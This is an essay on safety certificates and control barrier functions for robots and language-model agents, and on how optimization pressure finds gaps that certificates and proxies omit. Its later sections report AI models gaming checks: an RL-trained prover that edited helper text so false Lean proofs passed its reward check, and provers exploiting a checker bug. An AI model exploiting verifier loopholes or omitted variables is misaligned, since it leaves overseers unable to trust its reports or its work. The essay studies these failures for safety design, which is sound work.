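# Optimization pressure on the variables a safety certificate omits

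## Safety certificates and the variables they leave out

A safety certificate is a mathematical proof that a system, as modeled, never enters a forbidden set of states. Engineers have built such proofs for cars that keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, for quadrotors and for walking robots, and some now apply them to software agents that run on language models. The proof applies to the equations that model the system, and these may leave out some of the quantities that affect safety.

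The idea of safety as something to prove comes from computer science. Leslie Lamport introduced it in 1977, in work on the correctness of programs, with the intuition that bad things do not happen. The mathematics dates to the 1940s, when Nagumo worked out the exact conditions under which a moving system can never leave a given set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) recounts how others rediscovered the result more than once before it became the tool engineers use today.

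### From a proof about all time to a check at each instant

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at a given moment, such as a robot's position and speed. The control input u is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor command or a steering angle. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes, given x and u. The designer picks a function h that is zero or positive on every safe state and negative on every unsafe one. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set.

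A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, require this for every starting point in the set and for as long as the motion continues. The certificate has to establish forward invariance, and Nagumo's condition reduces that task to checking that h is not falling wherever it equals zero, which is at the edge of the set. The condition does not restrict how h changes in the interior. Some earlier barrier methods never let h fall at all, which is safe but far stricter than necessary. If h measures a robot's distance from a wall, for example, such a rule prevents the robot from moving toward the wall even from across the room.

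A control barrier function relaxes the rule. At every state, at least one available input must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Far from the edge h is large, so the system may approach quickly. Closer in, the permitted speed of approach shrinks, and at the edge it is zero. Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, give a short proof that this suffices. Under the condition, h(t) can never drop below h(0)·e^(−αt), and a quantity that starts at zero or above and shrinks no faster than an exponential never turns negative. The condition is not needlessly strict either. For a closed and bounded safe set with a well-behaved edge, Ames and colleagues report that if any controller at all can keep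 the system inside, then h meets the general definition.

A safety filter applies the condition in practice. It passes any action the certificate allows and replaces any other, usually with the closest allowed action. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) have designers compute the certificate offline and the filter apply it online to incoming commands. These commands can come from any controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that override or adjust the models' commands before they reach the machinery.

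### A robot and a wall

Take a robot that moves along a line and whose controller sets its speed directly, so that dx/dt = u. There is a wall at x = 10. Let h = 10 − x, the distance left, and let α = 1. When the robot moves forward at speed u the distance shrinks at the same speed, so dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes −u ≥ −(10 − x), which is to say

u ≤ 10 − x

At x = 8 the limit is 2, so the filter passes a command of 1 unchanged and reduces a command of 5 to 2. If the controller keeps commanding 5, the filter holds the speed equal to the remaining distance, and the robot follows the curve x = 10 − 2e^(−t), with t in seconds. It is at about 9.26 after one second and 9.90 after three, and it never reaches 10.

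The proof covers every sequence of commands that the filter lets through, so the robot will not hit this wall, however foolishly or cleverly the controller picks its commands. This holds as long as the robot actually moves according to dx/dt = u.

### A motor of uncertain strength

Real motors do not obey so exactly. Suppose the robot moves at dx/dt = θ·u, where θ is a fixed number somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. This is parametric uncertainty: the model contains the quantity, and only its value is unknown. The condition is now −θ·u ≥ −(10 − x), and it has to hold for every θ in the range. For a robot moving forward the worst case is the strongest motor, θ = 1.2, which gives

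u ≤ (10 − x)/1.2

At x = 8 the limit falls from 2 to about 1.67. The robot may move more slowly than necessary, but the guarantee holds whatever the value of θ.

Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) treat the general problem in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*. Their unknowns are fixed coefficients, such as damping or errors in mass. They assume a known lower and upper bound on each, which engineers can get from specifications, measurements or physical limits. Their method also estimates the coefficients and tightens the bounds while the system runs, so it can be less cautious over time. In the toy example, evidence that θ is at most 1.1 would raise the limit at x = 8 to about 1.82.

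Even the old limit of 10 − x would have kept the robot from hitting the wall, because an error that multiplies the command shrinks to zero with the command. But if a slope adds a constant 0.5 to the robot's speed, the same limit lets its position tend to x = 10.5, half a unit past the wall. Xu and colleagues proved the general result that a system under small disturbances stays within a somewhat larger set than its designer intended. Subtracting 0.5 from the limit corrects for the slope. *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (2023) calls such an allowance a "compensation term", and robust certificates extend the idea to some effects missing from the basic equations, such as a bounded lag in the actuators.

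These repairs all rely on the designer knowing where the unknown enters the problem and having some limit on how large its effect can be.

### A load that is not in the model

The robot could instead be a software agent, a program in which a language model pursues a task by running commands and calling other programs. Its operator wants it to respect two quotas, one on disk space and one on processor time. Linux has tools for setting limits of this kind. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the operating system sorts programs into control groups and limits each group's use of resources. The paper also reports the processor and memory use of coding agents on 144 software tasks, where memory could jump to 15.4 times its average for a second or two. Setting quotas for agents is therefore a real engineering problem.

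Suppose h₁ and h₂ are correctly specified, where h₁ is the disk space left under the quota and h₂ is the processor time left in the current accounting period. The filter refuses any action that would make either negative. The certificate is correct, since a proof shows that neither ever becomes negative.

The agent also fetches data from someone else's service, which can absorb 200 requests per second from this agent before a queue builds up. One plan sends 10 requests per second and spends the rest of its processor time compiling code. Another plan sends 1,000 requests per second and compiles nothing. If both plans use half of the disk quota and half of the processor quota at every moment, then h₁ and h₂ are always identical under the two plans, and the filter passes both. The first plan creates no queue, but under the second the queue grows by 800 requests per second, or 48,000 in a minute.

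A margin like the one used for the motor would not fix this. If the operator cuts both quotas by a fifth, both plans still fit. Cutting them by more than half stops the harmful plan but also the harmless one, because the two are identical in the model's variables. Plans that fit under the smaller quotas can still differ in their requests, which the model leaves out.

Every request uses some processor time, so a small enough processor quota limits the number of requests, and a quota of zero prevents them entirely. But to turn the quota into a bound on the load, the operator has to know the least processor time a request can use and the most work it can cause at the other end. A one-line query, for example, can set off a search through an entire database. The model includes neither number. If the operator finds both and adds them to the certificate, the certificate no longer omits the load.

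Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove a result of this form in *Latent Safety Filters* for controllers that work from a compressed description of a physical system. A certificate that depends only on the description assigns the same value to every state with that description, so the value cannot exceed the true safety of the least safe state. If the safety of those states has no lower bound, no finite value is valid. Mootz et al. construct a system in which the model predicts the description's motion with zero error while an omitted coordinate grows without limit. No certificate exists for this system, and no monitor that receives only the description and the control input can distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

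A more concrete example is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 meters to either side. The description includes the pole's angle and its rate of change but not the cart's position. In two simulated runs, the descriptions are identical throughout, but the carts cross opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0.

In the same paper, Mootz and colleagues change the example so that the omitted coordinate can lower safety only by a limited amount. A certificate then exists again, but it requires a finite margin. Omitting a variable therefore rules out a certificate only when nothing the designer knows limits the harm, as in the quota example, where the queue has no upper limit.

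### Why certificates omit variables

Every model leaves some variables out, and one good reason is to limit computation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, notes that a standard family of grid-based methods needs exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. In *Uppaal Coshy*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) present a tool that computes safety filters automatically and, for this reason, lets users omit variables, which it then fixes at their starting values. They warn that a careless omission can make the filter unsound. As a rule of thumb, they suggest omitting a variable if it always has the same value when the controller acts, or if it only tracks something like cost. In their example of a bouncing ball, a clock can be omitted because it always reads zero when the player acts. The load on another company's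 service would meet neither condition.

The other reason is that designers cannot include a hazard they have not thought of. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that most filters that run during operation take the relevant hazards as given, and that keeping a person safe may depend at once on distance, force, temperature and the object in the robot's hand. A designer who thinks of safety only as distance will omit the other three.

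The choice of variables is especially open for software agents, because there is no physics to suggest them. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) describe the state of an agent's task by a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer picks. In their file-system test, these include whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there and whether it has confirmation. From logs of ordinary operation, they compute a bound on the probability of irreversible harm that applies to every controller that respects their filter, including a hostile one. Seven controllers, six of them language models at various sizes and settings, ran 1,050 episodes with the filter and had no unsafe outcomes. Without the filter, 84.7% of the worst controller's episodes ended in harm.

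"Unsafe" in those trials means unsafe according to the chosen facts. Baheri and Wei's central assumption is that these facts and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of what happens next, so the rest of the history adds nothing. They check this on the logs. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, the check detected the omission in 4 of the 7 cases with enough data to test. They acknowledge that such a check can refute a choice of facts but cannot certify it. The check looks for omitted quantities that affect the recorded ones. A burden on somebody else's server might not change anything in the agent's own file system, and the check would then miss it.

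Such burdens do cause damage. GitHub, where many of the world's software developers keep their code, had a major outage on August 17, 2026, that lasted almost eight hours. Campbell (2026), in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*, reports that a new peak in traffic caused capacity failures. Hochstein (2026), in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*, quotes the company's explanation that a helper process, called a sidecar, had reached its limit on simultaneous connections, and that automatic scaling did not respond because its policy "watched host service but not sidecar limits". Traffic reached the unwatched limit by growing, and neither account suggests that anyone was searching for it.

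### Gaps, proxies and pressure

A gap is an option that the certificate approves but that is unsafe because of a variable the certificate omits. The plan with 1,000 requests per second is a gap. The base rate is the share of gaps among approved options drawn without regard to the objective. If 10 of 1,000 approved plans would overload the service, the base rate is 1%, and an agent that picked an approved plan at random would overload the service one time in a hundred.

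Agents choose according to an objective, not at random. The objective is normally a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The number of tasks an agent finishes is a proxy for useful work. Proxies can also serve as safety tests. The two quotas, for example, stand in for the wish that the agent not get in anybody's way.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection process favors options that score high on its objective, compared with drawing at random. An agent that drafts one plan at random and carries it out exerts none. An agent that drafts ten and keeps the highest-scoring one exerts some, and one that searches through a million exerts a great deal. The base rate describes only the agent that chooses at random, and the argument depends on whether it is still a fair guide to the others.

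When a safety certificate constrains a capable optimizer on the variables in the certificate's model, does the search for a higher score lead to gaps in that model more often than their base rate would suggest? If so, can weaker optimization, or a penalty for changing the world too much, reduce the danger?

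## Meeting a gap by chance and being steered into it

The claim is that an agent choosing among approved plans by score encounters gaps more often than their base rate, and that the difference grows with optimization pressure.

Let b be the base rate of gaps among approved options. Suppose an optimizer draws k approved options at random and keeps the one with the highest score, so that k is a simple measure of optimization pressure. Let p(k) be the probability that the option it keeps is a gap. With k = 1 there is nothing to compare, so p(1) = b. The claim is that p(k) rises with k, and so exceeds b whenever k is greater than 1.

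The argument for the claim has five premises:

1. The certificate constrains only the variables in its model.
2. Some approved options are unsafe because of an omitted variable.
3. The optimizer can influence that variable.
4. Among approved options, gaps tend to score higher on the objective than the rest.
5. The optimizer is strong enough to find them.

The closest earlier statement is probably *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum. It describes designers who forbid one bad behavior after another, while the system moves each time to the most similar behavior still allowed. The article predicts this when the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar behaviors, and the designers have not fully specified what they value. Tic-tac-toe is not rich enough, since a person can check every square. Chess is,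 but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of good play. The article also compares the pattern to companies that respond to a new law by adopting a practice that barely complies with it. The argument about certificates does not need a history of patches, because a certificate can be correct from the first day and still approve gaps.

### Removing the premises

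Suppose the software agent with the two quotas is meant to finish as many tasks as possible. One of its approved plans overloads another company's service by sending 1,000 requests per second.

Premise 1 is false if the operator has turned the quotas into a bound on the load, and some certificates hold for every input of a certain kind. Premise 2 is false if the service can absorb more requests than any approved plan could send. The model then still omits the load, but harmlessly. When both premises hold, the result is what *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls a specification error, in which a hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraint that the system uses to evaluate plans.

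Suppose instead that the danger comes entirely from other customers' traffic. The service may collapse while the agent is running, but no plan makes this more or less likely, so the agent's way of choosing does not matter. This is why the argument needs premise 3. But influence has to include exposure. A delivery robot cannot change the weather, but it can choose a route over an icy bridge, and if the model omits ice, that route can be a gap.

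Without premise 5, the optimizer will not favor gaps, however high they score. The simplest case is an agent that drafts a single plan.

### A thousand plans

The argument depends mainly on premise 4. As before, 10 of the 1,000 approved plans are gaps, so b = 1%. The agent drafts k plans at random, possibly with repeats, and carries out the one with the highest score. The last row is for an agent that compares all 1,000 plans.

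| Plans compared | Gaps outscore all other plans | Score and gap are unrelated | Gaps score below all other plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | practically never |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | practically never |
| all 1,000 | always | 1% | never |

If gaps outscore everything else, the agent picks one whenever at least one of its k drafts is a gap, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^k. If gaps score lowest, it picks one only when every draft is a gap. All three columns have the same certificate, number of gaps and search strength. They differ only in how gaps relate to scores, and this determines whether more pressure raises, lowers or doesn't change the chance of picking a gap.

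Choosing among high-scoring plans can steer an agent into gaps even if only some of those plans are gaps. If three of the ten highest-scoring plans are gaps, an agent that picks one of those ten at random gets a gap 30% of the time, which is thirty times the base rate.

For a strong optimizer, however, premise 4 has to hold at the top of the scale, and a higher average score is not enough. Suppose all ten gaps score exactly 70, while the other plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. The best of three drafts is a gap 1.5% of the time, slightly above the base rate. The best of ten is a gap only 0.4% of the time, because at least one of the ten usually scores above 70.

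At the top, though, a tiny advantage can decide the outcome. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in his 2018 essay *Optimization Amplifies*. If we draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one farthest from 0.499, the winner is about as likely to be near 0 as near 1. If we draw a very large set, the winner is almost certainly near 1, because 1 is 0.002 farther from 0.499 than 0 is. Changing the target to 0.501 makes the winner almost certainly near 0. Similarly, a single plan that overloads the service and finishes one more task than the best harmless plan will rarely appear among ten drafts, but any search that covers all 1,000 will select it.

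Premise 4 may or may not hold for the agent with the two quotas. The other company's machines do work that does not count against the agent's quotas, so heavy use of the service may let the agent finish more tasks within the same limits. But the growing queue at the service also delays the answers the agent is waiting for, and after a while the harmful plan may finish fewer tasks than the modest one. We cannot tell from the certificate which plan would finish more. Some theorems give general conditions under which optimizing some attributes pushes omitted ones to extremes. Where those conditions do not hold, premise 4 needs evidence from the particular case.

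One general reason to expect the premise to hold is that errors can raise a plan's score. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a search selects the actions with the most favorable predicted outcomes and can therefore amplify errors in the model that makes the predictions. A plan may score well because the model leaves out what is bad about it.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose the operator tests 100 of the approved plans, picked at random. The probability that all of them are harmless, and the tests therefore find no gap, is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Bringing that probability below 5% takes 299 tests.

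Even this assumes that the tester will recognize a gap when they meet one. A tester who watches only disk space and processor time will pass all ten. *Towards Safe World Models* makes the same point about simulation, arguing that simulating the costs in a constraint cannot reveal a hazard that the constraint omits.

If testers do watch the right variable, a long run of clean tests is good evidence that gaps are rare, but much weaker evidence about the plan an optimizer will choose. When gaps outscore everything else, the best of k plans is a gap with the same probability that k random tests would find at least one. To have the same chance of finding a gap as the agent, the operator would have to test about as many plans as the agent compares. If one plan in 100,000 is a gap, a thousand random tests come out clean 99% of the time, yet an agent that compares a million plans will almost certainly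 choose a gap.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes a related distinction between an error that looks small on tested examples and an error with a known limit for every policy. Only the first kind can be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. If the score never differs from the true value by more than ε, the top-scoring option is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because the score can overrate the winner by up to ε and underrate the best option by up to ε. This bound accounts for the hazard only if the "true value" includes it.

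### Bugs in formally verified systems

Gaps also turn up when nobody is optimizing for anything that favors them. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. For more than eight months, the researchers read the code and documentation, wrote test cases and ran a fuzzer, a tool that in this study simulated problems such as duplicated network packets and failed disk operations. They also checked whether bugs found in one system appeared in the others.

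They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, which connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications, which state what a proof has to establish. They looked specifically for bugs in the protocols that keep the copies consistent and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems.

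Several bugs came from factors that the proofs ignored. In Verdi, a server crashed when another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The crashing code, which Verdi's tools had generated from a proved program, ran out of stack memory, a working area of limited size whose use the proof did not cover. Chapar's servers were written for a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A single duplicated packet could overwrite newer data with older data.

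These were engineers' oversights, and events such as a lost packet or a lagging server were enough to trigger many of them. The study is good evidence for premise 2, but it cannot show how often an optimizer would pick such a gap, because it had no optimizer and no scores. With three systems and 16 bugs, it is also too small to give a general rate.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest why the proved parts held up so well. A proved component fails only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain another that hides it. This is reassuring when the mistakes are independent, because one will then seldom hide the other.

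A search can make them match, as the same study shows on a small scale. IronFleet discards duplicate requests so that the same operation does not run twice, but its specification did not require this. Its developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They then built a tool that makes random edits to functions the developer chooses, guided only by whether the verifier accepts the result. For three functions, it needed on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a version that lacked the feature and still passed.

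A newer test had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post from April 2026, describes 105 million fuzzing runs on a compression program with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An AI agent directed the runs, which found no memory errors in the program's own code but did find two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. One was in the software that runs all Lean programs, and the other was in a part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about.

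### Proof checkers under selection

Training a model against a proof checker favors whatever the checker accepts, even if the proof is false. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward check tested whether the text was valid Lean and the target theorem was unchanged. It did not restrict the surrounding text, such as helper definitions, so the model could edit that text in ways that made a false proof pass.

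Around the 80th training step, the pass rate rose sharply. The researchers investigated, found the loophole, repaired the check and resumed training from step 80. They then compared two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems. The version that continued with the flawed check to step 100 wrote 999 proofs that this check accepted, but only 286 of them passed the repaired one. The version that trained with the repaired check to step 96 wrote 702 proofs that the flawed check accepted, and 499 of them passed the repaired one. The share of accepted proofs that failed the repaired check was 71% for the first version and 29% for the second.

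Both versions shared the first 80 steps of training with the flawed check, so the 29% is not a base rate. But this also gave them the same starting point, and about 20 more steps under different checks made them very different. Premise 4 held here even though every accepted proof counted as a success, because training favors ways of writing proofs, and a trick that works on almost any problem earns the reward more often than honest attempts, many of which fail.

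Another loophole shows the role of premise 5. Older versions of Lean had a bug that could hide a missing step in a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a family of models trained to write proofs, were invalid for this reason. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the smaller model in the family on 659 competition problems and audited every accepted proof. With 32 attempts per problem, 4 of the 13 accepted proofs depended on a missing step, and with 128 attempts, 8 of 18 did. When a tree search used the checker's verdicts to decide where to look next, the corresponding figures were 11 of 27 and 19 of 44.

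The numbers are small, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute them to the search procedure. Any accepted proof counted as a solution in this setup, so nothing ranked invalid proofs above valid ones. More search produced more invalid proofs, but their share barely changed with the tree search, at 41% and 43%.

On two sets of physics problems, none of the same model's accepted proofs were invalid. In one set of 200 problems, it tried something resembling the trick on a single problem and failed. The loophole was still open, but Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model did not know formal physics well enough to construct the surroundings that the trick needs. Two other models had no accepted proofs that were invalid on any of the problems.

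### Attack and intent

In computer security, people usually worry about rare failures because an opponent might cause them. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast ordinary bad luck, which they call Murphy's computer, with a network on which somebody hostile alters messages so that the answers are wrong at the worst possible moment. Selection, like an attack, makes gaps come up far more often than their base rate, but it differs in which gaps come up. An attacker wants the harm and will use a gap even if it loses something by doing so, whereas an optimizer reaches only the gaps that score well. If the plan with 1,000 requests per second finished fewer tasks than the modest plan, the agent would discard it, but an attacker might still choose it. An operator could therefore protect the service from the agent, though not from an attacker, by making each request lower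 the score enough. The certificate would still approve the plan.

Selection can favor outputs that exploit a gap in the certificate even when the model has no wish to evade it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines safety hacking, without reference to motive, as an output that passes a learned safety test but violates the true constraint. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) concludes from a collection of anecdotes that optimization pressure can exploit any freedom that a system's environment leaves open. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek's own report on its prover had described the trick as common in the smaller model. Training on a checker's verdicts could make the trick common even if nothing in the model represented it as cheating.

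In other cases, someone clearly exploits a gap on purpose. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a flaw in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs. Ramana Kumar had discovered that a malicious program could make the kernel accept any statement, even a false one. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar deliberately used the flaw in a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, to publicize his company, and anyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it was cheating. An agent that drafts 100 plans and sorts them by the number of tasks finished doesn't need to know about a gap to exploit it. If the plans that use the gap finish the most tasks, the sorting puts them first, even if no line of the agent's code mentions the certificate.

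## Why optimizing some variables drives others to extremes

An objective usually depends on only some of the variables in a system. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) remarked that a system optimizing such an objective will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

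An optimizer gains nothing by moving an omitted variable to an extreme unless that variable affects the objective, at least indirectly. It can gain when changing the omitted variable frees resources that can improve the counted variables. For example, a delivery company that measures only speed has a reason to shorten its drivers' breaks but no reason to repaint its vans. Premise 4, that gaps tend to score higher than other approved options, depends partly on whether such trade-offs are available.

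### Attributes that share a resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes. People always prefer more of each attribute, so the true utility U(s) of a state s rises with every attribute. A second function, C(s), measures how much of a limited resource the state uses, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing anything people value uses more of the resource. Each attribute has a lower bound, and both functions are continuous.

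The optimizer receives a proxy that depends on only some of the L attributes and increases with each of those, and it changes the state gradually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that every state along its path is feasible and that the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle on the sum of revenue and engagement quality as a proxy for true utility.

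Suppose that all four lower bounds are 0, and that the system starts with diversity and well-being at 7 and the other two attributes at 1. One route to the proxy's maximum passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

All four states use the entire resource, but the tradeoff between revenue and diversity changes along the way. At the start, giving up a little diversity adds about seven times as much revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the tradeoff is one for one. At (7, 7, 1, 1) a small gain in revenue removes about seven times as much diversity. The proxy omits this loss, so the optimizer keeps going. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true utility by 1.86, but someone watching only the proxy would see steady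 improvement throughout.

### Why the omitted attributes reach their minimum

Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell holds for every proxy of this kind. If the state settles down as the optimizer works, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lower bound. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose the state settles at a point where some omitted attribute is still above its lower bound.
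2. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy does not depend on it and stays the same, while C falls, which leaves some of the resource unused.
3. Spend the unused resource on a small increase in an attribute that the proxy counts. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase is feasible.
4. The proxy is now higher than before. The point in step 1 was therefore not the proxy's maximum, and an optimizer that goes all the way would not have settled there.

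At (7, 7, 1, 1), for example, cutting diversity from 1 to 0.5 lowers its square from 1 to 0.25, which frees 0.75 of the 100 units. This is enough to raise revenue from 7 to about 7.05. The proxy rises by about 0.05, but the designers lose about 0.45 overall.

An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster. People may care very little about it, or its minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the end state in Theorem 1 may even be the best one.

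### When the loss has no limit

Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the end state can be arbitrarily bad. The condition concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds for now. For every choice of u, this set must be compact, meaning that it contains its own edges and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u.

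If the condition holds, fully optimizing any proxy of the kind described brings utility down to any given level u or lower, provided that at least one attribute the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

The proof that the condition suffices extends the previous one. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy value among the feasible states with utility of at least u. If the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough, lowering that attribute and raising a counted one, as before, produces a feasible state with a higher proxy value. Any feasible state with a higher proxy value must have utility below u, so an optimizer that pursues the highest proxy value will end up with utility below u.

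Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. If the lower bound of y is 0, the optimizer ends at about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. If the bound is −100, it ends at about (4.32, −100), with a utility of −95.7. It lowers y by 100 units to raise x by 0.07 because the proxy omits y.

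Neth also gives an example where the condition fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y raises utility by 1, however far the process goes, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes utility. This depends on the designers having picked y. If they had picked x, optimization would move units from y to x and lower utility without limit.

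The difference is whether returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility added by a small increase in it, divided by the amount of the resource that increase uses. They prove that, under some technical requirements, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls toward zero as the attribute grows. Most things people value probably behave somewhat like this. For example, the thousandth advertisement of the day adds less than the first and leaves less room for everything else.

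### Two objections to compactness

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong test for when optimizing a proxy does harm, partly because it is too weak. In the example with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and lower bounds of 0, compactness holds and the optimizer always ends with a utility of about 4.25. This is worse for a system that starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but better for one that starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4, because the lower bound stops the exchange before the losses outweigh the gains. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only when the bound is low enough.

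Neth's second reason is that the condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If utility can never fall below 0, then every state that satisfies the constraint has utility of at least 0, and with the lower bounds set aside, these states extend to infinity. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but maximizing x leads to the same corner, and a system that starts at (3, 3) still ends worse off.

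The second objection matters more for safety. Many harms are bounded. For example, a service cannot be more than completely unavailable. A theorem that covers only unlimited losses would exclude most of the hazards operators face.

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. In the example, the best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64, so the condition holds. By Theorem 1, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound at the proxy's maximum, so that maximum cannot be the best state. But missing the best state is a mild failure, and the system that started at (2, 2) and improved misses it too.

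*Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is now above its lower bound, and that any feasible state with this attribute at its bound is worse than the present one. The condition holds from (3, 3), because no state with y at 0 has a utility above 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2). Where it holds, Theorem 1 implies that fully optimizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing. Both conditions depend only on how the states rank, so a floor under utility does not affect them.

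The Actual Balance condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it stipulates that the omitted variable matters enough to outweigh any gain elsewhere. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. This defense is more convincing for an old institution than for a new system that starts from a poor position. An operator can still use the condition to ask whether any possible gain would compensate for having the omitted variable at its worst.

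Harm can occur even when Actual Balance fails. In the recommendation example, a feed with no diversity could still reach a utility of 17.3 if the other three attributes were equal, and so could a feed with no well-being. Actual Balance fails because 17.3 is above the starting utility of 16. Optimizing the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1, because it drives both omitted attributes, diversity and well-being, to zero together.

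None of these results gives a rate. Neth points out that they describe the long run, and that predicting how soon the harm begins would require assumptions about the optimizer's route. On the route in the table, the proxy rose from 2 to 10 before true utility began to fall.

### Updating the proxy

If a fixed proxy works for a while and then fails, someone could replace it before it fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who checks the system at regular intervals and can give it a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case these checks don't help, because an optimizer could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only as far as doing so improves a counted one.

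Under this assumption, the proxy should count the currently most sensitive attributes. Theorem 3 then guarantees that, close to the current state, any rise in the proxy is also a rise in true utility. If the person checks often enough relative to the optimizer's speed, these small improvements add up.

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being have about 0.07, so the designers' proxy is the right one. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop optimizing. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the order has reversed, so the right proxy would count diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process reaches the best feasible state when proxy updates are combined with a rule that holds all unmentioned attributes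 fixed.

Neth replies that people use a proxy because they lack certain measurements, and the remedy requires those same measurements. Different attributes become important in different states, so whoever applies it has to be able to measure all of them. They also have to know how true utility changes, because sensitivity is defined in terms of it. Neth is more hopeful about the less demanding rule of stopping when things get worse.

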